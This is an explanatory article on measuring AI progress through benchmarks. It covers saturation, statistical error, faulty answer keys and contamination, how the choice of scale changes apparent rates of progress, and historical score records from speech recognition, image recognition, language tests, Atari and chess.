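# Rates of AI benchmark progress and composite capability indices

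## Benchmarks, scores and saturation: the basic terms

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or bugs in real software. The usual score is the share of tasks a model gets right. Because every model faces the same tasks, researchers can compare a model released this month with one from three years ago, and much of what people believe about the speed of AI progress is based on series of such scores. These series tend to be short because benchmarks saturate, meaning they stop separating the best models from one another. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, estimates that a benchmark takes one to three years to saturate.

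### One benchmark from release to retirement

GPQA Diamond has gone from difficult to saturated. It has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. It is the most carefully vetted part of a larger set, GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. GPQA stands for "Google-proof Q&A", meaning that a web search should not be enough to find the answers.

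Rein wrote in a post on an NYU blog that the team paid specialists almost $100 an hour on average. By his rough breakdown, one specialist took half an hour to write a question, two others from the same field each spent a quarter of an hour trying to answer it, and three skilled people from other fields also tried. The total cost was about $120,000, not counting Rein's salary. The Diamond subset keeps only questions that both same-field specialists answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a demonstrable mistake. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* gives a further condition, that at most one of the three outsiders answered correctly.

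Vals AI is a company that runs benchmarks on new models as they come out. In its GPQA results, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, got 31% right. GPT-4o (May 2024) reached 50%, o1 (December 2024) 73%, GPT-5 (August 2025) 86% and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) 95.5%. The frontier is the best score any model has reached by a given date. At the start of September 2026, no newer model on Vals AI's list had passed Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.2% and Grok 4.6 at 94.7%. Vals AI declared the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new releases. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, still lists current models. Its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* has GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on one setting and 96.1% on another, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses GPQA as the main example of a benchmark design that no longer works,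 in which the questions are text-only, easy to grade and answerable by human experts within several hours.

Few benchmarks are formally retired. More often, developers just stop publishing their scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models have no published score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The best models were already scoring near the maximum on both. A missing score is weak evidence of saturation, though, since a developer may also leave out a benchmark because of cost or strategy.

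### Floor, ceiling and human baseline

GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. This is the benchmark's guessing floor, and GPT-3.5 scored only six points above it. A model can score below the floor if it often fails to put its answers in the required form, because those answers get no credit. For this reason, Yi-34B-Chat scored only 15% over 16 runs by Epoch AI.

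The ceiling is the highest score a model can reach given the errors in the test. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) draws on an earlier check of MMLU's answers, which flagged 374 of 5,984 questions (6.25%) as faulty. If the answer key is wrong on all of those, a model that knows every true answer scores about 94%. Such errors are hard to count in advance. For FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult math problems, Epoch AI first estimated from a second review of a random subsample that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. The June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

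Faulty tests can lower the highest achievable score, just as faulty answer keys can. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source software projects, and a model passes a task if its code fix passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that works only from the task descriptions should not score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

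Rein estimated that between 74% and 100% of GPQA Diamond's questions are sound, and guessed that the true share is towards the upper end. Scores of 96% are consistent with that guess, but he cautioned that some mistakes are predictable, so a strong model can learn to pick the option that the question writer wrongly believed to be correct. He argued that once scores exceed the share of sound questions, further gains increasingly measure skill at predicting the question writers' errors.

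The human baseline is the score that people get on the same tasks, and it depends a good deal on which people and which tasks. Specialists scored 65% on the full set of questions that Rein's team collected. Artificial Analysis gives this 65% as the expert score for GPQA Diamond, but it comes from the full set, and the filter for Diamond favoured questions on which the specialists did well. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and they scored just under 70%, according to a press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 77.3%, becoming the first model to outscore these experts. OpenAI added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. The benchmark stayed useful for well over a year afterwards, while the top score rose another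 18 points.

OpenAI reported 77.3% for o1, four points above Vals AI's figure for the same model. Such discrepancies are common. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings, such as the wording of the prompt. A score history is most reliable when one party ran all the models in the same way.

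### Why 96% and 97% can be the same result

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are alike but not close to that limit, the paper calls this stagnation. For instance, the leading models might all be stuck at 20%, and a new kind of model could spread the scores out again. The definition does not include human performance, because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another. The paper also gives a numerical index of saturation, computed from the scores of the top five models.

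"Statistically alike" has an exact meaning. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that someone could have written. Another sample would have produced a slightly different score. The typical size of that chance variation is the standard error, and where every answer is either right or wrong, its formula is

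SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

with p the share correct and n the number of questions. Take model A at 96% and model B at 97%, each on 200 questions:

- SE of A = √(0.96 × 0.04 / 200) = 0.0139, or 1.4 percentage points
- SE of B = √(0.97 × 0.03 / 200) = 0.0121, or 1.2 points
- SE of the difference = √(0.0139² + 0.0121²) = 0.0184, or 1.8 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For B's lead, that gives 1.0 ± 3.6 points, or from 2.6 points behind A to 4.6 points ahead, so these scores are not enough to tell which model is better.

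When two models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which is more precise because the luck of drawing easy or hard questions largely cancels out. Here, A got 192 questions right and B got 194. Even in the most favourable case, where B solved everything A solved and two questions more, the interval shrinks only to about 1.0 ± 1.4 points, which still includes zero. The models would then differ on only two questions, and if they were equally good, the same model would get both of those right half the time by chance. Without the pairing, a one-point gap between scores this high would need roughly 2,600 questions to be statistically significant.

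GPQA Diamond's 198 questions were enough to separate earlier models. GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5 by 20 points, and the standard error on the difference was about five points, so the gap was very unlikely to be chance. Since then, the gaps between the top models have shrunk much faster than the standard error. The same unpaired calculation, treating each score on the September 2026 Vals AI list as a single pass through the questions, does not separate the leader from any of the next 23 models, which score as low as 90.9%. Those 23 include GPT-5.6 Luna, whose price for input text is a twentieth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Question-by-question data would separate the leader from some of them.

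The problem affects more than one benchmark. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, reanalyses a public comparison of several models and reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The simple formula can also understate the noise when many questions in a reading test are about the same passage, because a model that misreads the passage gets several of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that the proper standard error was three times the simple one.

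### Terms for training and testing models

Most of the models in these comparisons are large language models. Developers first pretrain such a model, which means training it to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. They usually then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to an International AI Safety Report estimate cited in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*.

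A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first one available to the public, an early version of o1, in September 2024. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's written chain of thought, and reported that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning on each problem. In OpenAI's own tests, the full o1 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, so a new training method can cause a sudden jump in benchmark scores.

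A model's time horizon, a measure associated with the evaluation group METR, is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Time horizon is measured in minutes or hours and, unlike the percentage of correct answers, has no fixed upper limit.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, so a contaminated score partly reflects memory. OpenAI tested for it on SWE-bench Verified by having one model question others about the tasks for up to 15 turns. All the frontier models it examined could reproduce the original human fix, or word-for-word details of the task description, for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 because of this contamination and the benchmark's faulty tests. At that point, the best score was still 19 points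 short of perfect.

### Three questions for the evidence

Records of benchmark scores can help show how fast scores rise, whether the rise is speeding up, and whether it reflects growth in general capability or only improvement on the particular skills and questions in the tests.

The most direct evidence on the speed of progress comes from the score histories of single benchmarks and from surveys of how long many benchmarks lasted, while forecasting contests record what informed people had expected. The measured speed depends partly on the scale, and some analysts replace the share of correct answers with its log-odds, the logarithm of the share right over the share wrong. Acceleration is harder to detect because, as Epoch AI points out, a test can only rank models that are neither too weak nor too strong for it, and models now pass through that middle range so quickly that no single benchmark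 covers a long trend. Researchers therefore combine many overlapping benchmarks into a composite index, which gives each model one number, and compare its growth with training compute to see how much came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. To test whether the gains are general, they need other evidence, such as results on rebuilt test sets with fresh questions of the same kind, comparisons between fields such as mathematics and coding, and trials on real work. These checks matter because developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over smoothly to real applications, as Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* observes, and because practical problems are more varied than test questions.

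## How the choice of scale changes the measured rate of progress

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 50% in one year, then 75%, 90% and 97% over the next three years. Progress slowed down, sped up or held nearly steady, depending on which row of this table one reads.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50% | 75% | 90% | 97% |
| Gain in percentage points | – | 25 | 15 | 7 |
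| Share wrong | 50% | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| Errors fell by a factor of | – | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 3.48 |
| Rise in log-odds | – | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.28 |

Each year's gain in percentage points is smaller than the last. Errors, however, fall by a larger fraction each year. Year 1's best model makes half as many as year 0's, and year 3's makes fewer than a third as many as year 2's. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a share correct p, rise almost evenly. All the rows contain the same information, so more data of this kind could not show which one gives the true rate.

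GPQA Diamond has a similar history. Vals AI's scores rose by 23 points from GPT-4o to o1, 13 from o1 to GPT-5, and 9.5 from GPT-5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, with six to eight months between successive releases. Over the same three steps, the error rate fell by factors of 1.9, 1.9 and 3.1, and the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.99, 0.82 and 1.24.

### What each scale holds constant

Percentage scores count every question equally. On a 200-question benchmark, a ten-point gain always means 20 more right answers, but how much better a model must be to achieve it depends on how the designers spread the difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of roughly equal difficulty make a test very sensitive within a narrow range of capability, while varied questions cover a wide range less precisely. A steadily improving series of models would therefore go from low to high scores quickly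 on the first kind of test and slowly on the second. On both, gains must shrink as scores approach the maximum.

The share of the gap to human level that a model has closed is the same scale with different end points, so it shows the same slowdown. It also depends on whose score counts as human. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o closed 56% of the gap between GPT-3.5's score and the specialists' 65%, but only 49% if the human score is the roughly 70% achieved by the people OpenAI recruited. The scale loses its meaning once a model passes the human score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has closed 190% of the gap to the specialists' score.

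On the error scale, each halving of the error rate counts as the same amount of progress, whether from 50% to 25% or from 2% to 1%. This suits people who have to find and repair each mistake, but it understates the progress of weak models. A model that goes from 1% to 10% correct solves ten times as many problems, yet its error rate falls only from 99% to 90%.

Log-odds treat right and wrong answers symmetrically, so going from 1% to 10% adds 2.40, the same as going from 90% to 99%. Analysts also like log-odds because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and log-odds turn one common version of that curve into a straight line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) similarly assumes that a score rises roughly linearly with capability unless the benchmark is too easy or too hard. This assumption is convenient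 for modelling, but other curves can fit noisy scores about as well.

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which places 733 model versions on one scale, treats anything above 99.5% as 99.5% and anything below 0.5% as 0.5%. Log-odds become sensitive to small score changes well before those limits. Three more right answers out of 200 raise the log-odds by 0.06 for a model at 50%, and by 0.71 for a model at 97%. The measured gain also depends on the assumed ceiling and floor. If flawed questions cap GPQA Diamond scores at 97%, measuring against that cap raises the log-odds gain between GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 1.24 to 2.10. Correcting for the 25% that guessing earns raises the gain between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o from 0.80 to 1.75.

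Elo ratings, which come from chess, apply log-odds to head-to-head contests. The underlying model gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of strength, scaled so that a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. If the benchmark in the table were a fixed opponent, the yearly gains would be 191, 191 and 222 Elo points. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. When papers contrast "linear" progress in chess with exponential progress elsewhere, the difference may only be one of units.

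A given Elo gap always corresponds to the same odds of winning, but those odds also depend on how reliably a contest picks the better player. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will nearly always hire Alice, so her rating will be far higher. If the employer can only detect differences of 50%, the two will look about equal, even though Alice is still 10% more productive.

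Task length in human time, the scale behind METR's time horizon, seems to have the most natural unit. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use a simple model to show how it relates to error rates. Suppose a task has n steps, each of which fails independently with probability ε, and one failure ruins the whole task. The model then succeeds half the time on tasks of length

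n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69 / ε

If errors are independent and any error causes failure, an agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With a 0.5% error rate, that length is about 138 steps. If the error rate halves every year, the length doubles every year, so the exponential growth in task length and the ever smaller absolute drops in error are the same trend measured on different scales. Real agents can notice and repair their mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

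The human task times behind the measure are less reliable than they look. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster on tasks from METR's codebase than the people METR hired to set the times. At the upper end of the scale, a model that made no errors would have an infinite time horizon, but as Ord observes, this would only mean that it was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

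### Sudden jumps from all-or-nothing scoring

In 2022, researchers reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring rule often produced the jump. In their model, an answer needs L steps, each independently right with probability p, and is correct only if every step is right, so the expected score is p^L.

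If a task has ten independent steps and counts as solved only when all ten are correct, per-step accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% give scores of 11%, 35% and 60%. Improvement at lower accuracies barely changes the score, which rises only from 0.1% to 3% as per-step accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. On a 200-question test, a model with 50% per-step accuracy would probably get nothing right and look wholly incapable.

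Schaeffer and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects apparent progress, using four GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When an answer had to match exactly, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. When the researchers instead counted how many changes it would take to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance under exact matching. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two of the 39 preferred scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One was exact matching, and the other was a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability, and none otherwise. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, jumps under the multiple-choice rule disappeared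 under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* disputes part of this. One of the BIG-Bench counts relied on a formula that divides the total rise in score by the typical step between neighbouring models. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, despite the final 70-point jump. The survey also lists tasks where it finds that jumps remain after the metric is changed, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

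Stronger counter-evidence comes from experiments that use continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve sharply once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained addition models from different random starting points and scored each by its worst error on any single part of the answer, a continuous measure. The scores still fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly, which a harsh scoring rule applied to a smoothly varying skill would not explain.

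*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) also reports that models switch abruptly between ways of generalising during training, even when the switching is measured by probabilities. The same models' performance on ten common datasets was stable, however, so abrupt changes during training need not show up in ordinary benchmark scores. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, and that it remains unclear which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

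The jump in scores can still matter to users when the underlying trend is smooth. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a mostly correct software fix may still break the program, so benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified give no partial credit. A long flat start followed by a steep climb on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the underlying skill suddenly improved.

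### The argument that capability has no good vertical axis

Two essays from 2026 extend these doubts to nearly every graph of AI progress. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) argues that most benchmarks are collections of tasks without natural units. Their scores can roughly rank models, but the shape of a curve plotted from those scores means little. A 20-point jump on FrontierMath could mean that a model has become much better at mathematics, or that it has learned one technique that happens to solve 60 similar problems. Vaintrob has fewer concerns about measures such as time horizons and Elo.

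Determining whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down requires an interval scale, on which equal differences always mean equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius. Benchmark scores accurately measure the share of questions answered correctly, but they don't directly show how much ability differs. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. An ordinal scale gives only the order, so it stays valid under any transformation that keeps the order, and such a transformation can turn a slowdown into a speed-up.

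Composite indices also depend on a choice of scale. The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) come from its item response model, which assumes a curve linking capability to scores. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities need not be linear in the index. For example, when the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI would correspond to exponential growth in time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 amount to a 16-fold increase in time horizon.

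Lewis uses two Claude models to argue against treating time horizons as a direct measure of capability. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, that single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so the logarithm of the time horizon may be closer to capability. The example is a good reason not to treat minutes as units of general ability, but a weaker reason to prefer the logarithm, because it relies on an intuition about how large each advance was.

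An order-preserving change of scale does not affect which model scored higher, when a model first passed a given level, or how many months a rival took to match it. It also does not affect comparisons of how long two developers took to get from 50% to 90% on the same test, because both covered the same range. Claims of acceleration usually compare different ranges, such as 50–75% and 90–97%, so they depend on the scale. But a smooth change of scale cannot remove a sudden break in a trend, which is why Lewis looks for the cause of the apparent 2024 speed-up in a change of tests.

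Gaps between models are as sensitive to scale as growth rates are. Suppose a leader improves from 90% to 99% while a follower improves from 50% to 90%. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 9, but the follower goes from making five times as many errors as the leader to making ten times as many, and the gap in log-odds rises only slightly, from 2.20 to 2.40. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially, provided that both benefit from better hardware and methods and that more computing power never lowers scores. This happens because both approach the same limit, so a narrowing gap in percentage scores is poor evidence that the follower will catch up in other respects.

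The most practical reply to the essays is to choose a unit that suits the purpose of the measurement. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an agent's work every few hours and wants fewer errors in each batch, so the value of better models levels off as accuracy nears 100%. The other wants to hand over ever longer tasks and keeps benefiting as models improve. Both engineers have a sensible scale for their own needs without a unit of general capability.

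Human performance can also serve as an external anchor. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) places groups of people on scales like the ECI and estimates that the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks around the summer of 2026. This gives a point on the scale a concrete meaning, but it does not show that the steps below and above it are equal. The placement is also uncertain because four of the model's ten runs settled on a different solution, which shifted the estimated dates when models reach each group's level by a few months to years.

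Economic measures also have a clear unit, money, and Lewis considers them perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress. But they are no safer to extrapolate. One reader replied to the essay that Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years if its current trend continued.

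## Score histories of single benchmarks before large language models

Researchers in speech recognition, image recognition and computer chess kept comparable scores for decades before large language models existed. These records can be used to check whether scores follow an S-curve over time, with a slow start near the floor, a steep middle and a flat end. Most of the records show only part of that curve, and chess ratings have a different shape.

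### Telephone speech

Switchboard is a collection of English telephone conversations in which strangers discuss a set topic. Systems are usually scored by word error rate, which is the number of words a system adds, drops or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) gives the first published rate as about 78%, though that figure came from work on identifying speakers and topics. ISIP, a speech research group, puts the best result of the first full evaluation, in April 1995, at 43%. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists 19.3% for Cambridge University in 2000 and 15.2% for IBM in 2004, and reports 8.0% for IBM's new system.

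This is the closest to a complete S-curve among the old records, but its points do not all come from the same recordings. Cambridge's 19.3% error rate was for the Switchboard calls in a March 2000 test. NIST (2000), the US standards institute that ran the test, reports 25.4% for Cambridge on the full set, which also included calls between friends and relatives from the CallHome collection. Cambridge had the best system again in 2002, with an error rate of 23.9% on a test that included mobile phone calls. A chart joining 19.3% to 23.9% would make speech recognition appear to get worse.

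Researchers kept testing speech recognition systems on the Switchboard calls from 2000, so the later figures are comparable. The lowest word error rate on these calls fell by an average of 0.75 percentage points a year up to 2015, and then by 2.2 points in 17 months, to 5.8%. By then speech groups had switched to deep neural networks.

As error rates on the Switchboard test approached human levels, the human baseline began to matter, but nobody had measured it well. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced the usual figure of 4% to a "personal communication". They added the test calls to a transcription contractor's weekly work without comment and measured a human error rate of 5.9%, just above the 5.8% of Microsoft's system. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans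 and Machines*, had a fourth person check the work of three transcribers. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 5.5% for IBM's system. On the CallHome test, the same transcriber's error rate was 6.8% and the system's was 10.3%. One reason the system came closer to human accuracy on Switchboard is that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data.

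Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, lowered the record error rate to 4.3% and called this practically the benchmark's limit. Much of the remaining error came from the reference transcripts. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct the transcripts, changed some scoring rules, and rescored the same IBM system's output at 2.3%. Most of the corrections fixed errors from a script that had expanded every contraction, so that "I'm" became "I am" regardless of what the speaker had said. Under the new scoring, the two best human transcription services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%.

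### Handwritten digits and photographs

MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, was created because earlier digit sets failed as benchmarks. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues write in *Learning Algorithms for Classification* that they abandoned the first set, 1,200 digits written by 12 cooperative friends, when programs soon passed 99% accuracy. The second set was cut from handwritten postal codes, but an automatic program had damaged about 2% of the test images, which limited the attainable accuracy.

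In that first MNIST comparison, from 1995, a simple linear classifier had an error rate of 8.4% and the best system 0.7%, so the record begins with little error left to remove. The results list that LeCun, Cortes and Burges maintained in *The MNIST Database* reaches 0.23% in 2012, and *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020) gives 0.18% as the best result by 2020. Of the 10,000 test images, the number misclassified fell from 70 to 23 in 17 years, then to 18 in the next eight. That last drop is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about six images. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found 15 faulty labels in the test set, as reported in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

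The human error rate on MNIST is supposed to be 0.2%. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) described its system as the first to come near human performance. But *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) had already pointed out that nobody had determined the human error rate for the whole test set.

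Scores on ImageNet improved much faster. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed each year to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if none of its five guesses for a photograph matched the label. The error rates up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the later ones from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Best error rate | Log-odds of a correct answer |
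|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 0.93 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 1.06 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 1.63 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 2.02 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 2.63 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.30 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 3.77 |

The break came in 2012, when a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in the ImageNet contest. Two earlier winners are too few to establish the long stagnation that accounts of ImageNet often describe before this. The 2012 runner-up is better evidence of it, since it used older methods and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly higher than that of the 2011 winner. The break is visible on both scales. Log-odds rose by 0.12 from 2010 to 2011 and by an average of 0.56 a year from 2011 to 2015. Part of the later gain may reflect extra effort, since the contest drew 36 teams in 2014, compared with 24 in 2013 and 21 in 2010 to 2012 combined.

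One trained annotator had an error rate of 5.1% on 1,500 of the test images, and a second had 12.0% on a smaller sample. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported 4.94% in February 2015 and described it as the first published result below the human figure. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, which won the 2015 contest later that year. The February result was 0.16 points below the first annotator's error rate, which had a standard error of about 0.6 points. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that the result does not mean machine vision is better than human vision in general. Programs had an advantage on fine distinctions, such as those between the 120 breeds of dog in the test.

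After the contest ended, researchers kept using ImageNet but allowed only one guess per image. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports a best accuracy of 91% in 2021 and a gain of only 0.1 points the following year. Accuracy had levelled off nine points short of perfect, partly because of faulty labels. Northcutt and colleagues used a program to flag 5,440 suspicious labels among the 50,000 test images and showed each to five people, who confirmed 2,916 as faulty. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the original labels more often than smaller models did, but matched the corrected labels less often. This supports Rein's suspicion that top models gain points on GPQA by predicting mistakes in its answer key.

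Faulty labels explain only part of the gap. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a version of ImageNet that accepts several valid labels per photograph. The best models scored above 97%. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct answers, but the human reviewers judged 40% to be obviously wrong. A plateau below 100% can therefore reflect real model weaknesses as well as errors in the answer key.

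### Reading tests, Atari and chess

The fastest rise in scores on language benchmarks of the late 2010s took only months. These benchmarks included SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and GLUE and SuperGLUE, which each average scores on several language tasks.

| Benchmark | Score at release | Human score | Programs passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (exact answers) | 40% (2016) | 82% | January 2018 |
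| GLUE | about 70 (2018) | 87 | mid-2019 |
| SuperGLUE | about 71 (2019) | 90 | around the start of 2021 |

Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023) says that GLUE was saturated within a year of its release and SuperGLUE even faster. This holds if saturation means coming close to the human score, since Google's T5 model got within a point of it on SuperGLUE about five months after the benchmark's release. But models took longer to pass the human score on SuperGLUE than on GLUE, about 20 months compared with 14.

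The Atari benchmark consists of dozens of games, each with its own score history. Researchers usually scale the scores on each game so that random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN program exceeded 75% on 29 of 49 games but scored 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Programs rewarded for reaching unfamiliar screens passed the average human score on that game in 2018. In 2020 Agent57 beat the human score on every game in an enlarged set of 57. An average over all the games would have risen fairly smoothly through those years and hidden the early lack of progress on the hardest one.

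Of the long benchmark records, computer chess is the closest to linear. Mac Hack, the first program to enter human tournaments, played at roughly 1,400 Elo in 1967. Thirty years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated about 2,800. That is a gain of nearly 50 points a year, and Ord describes growth in Elo as roughly linear, which fits the progress since then. Scores have not levelled off because Elo ratings have no maximum and a program that has surpassed its opponents can play stronger ones.

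### Why steady growth in skill produces an S

The same chess programs' scores against a single fixed opponent would have followed an S-shaped curve. A player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score 9% of the available points, an equal player 50%, and a player rated 400 points above 91%. A program improving at a steady 50 rating points a year would spend decades near zero, rise from 9% to 91% in 16 years, and then slowly approach 100%.

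A benchmark whose questions are about equally hard works like that fixed opponent. Suppose a model's skill grows by one unit a year, and its log-odds of solving a question equal its skill minus the question's difficulty. The table compares a test whose questions all have difficulty 5 with one whose difficulties are spread evenly from 0 to 10.

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 |
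|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions equally hard | 1% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| Difficulty spread evenly | 7% | 21% | 40% | 60% | 79% | 93% |

On the first test, nearly half of the rise occurs between years 4 and 6. Real benchmarks tend to resemble this test because their designers take questions from one source, such as graduate exams, and discard those that are too easy.

Most of the score histories above lack a slow start. Programs already scored 40% on SQuAD, about 70 on GLUE, 72% on ImageNet and over 99% on MNIST when those benchmarks were new. Designers tend to choose tasks on which existing methods make some progress, so a history often begins during the period of rapid improvement or after it.

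The steep middle of a score history can also reflect a real speedup in progress. A new method can raise skill quickly, and its success can attract more researchers. Researchers cannot easily distinguish these causes from a cluster of similarly difficult questions by looking at one benchmark, but comparing related benchmarks can help. Error rates on Switchboard and ImageNet both began to fall faster in the first half of the 2010s, when both fields adopted deep neural networks. The two tests share no questions, so a common cause is more likely than clusters that happened to affect both at the same time.

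### What one history can and cannot show

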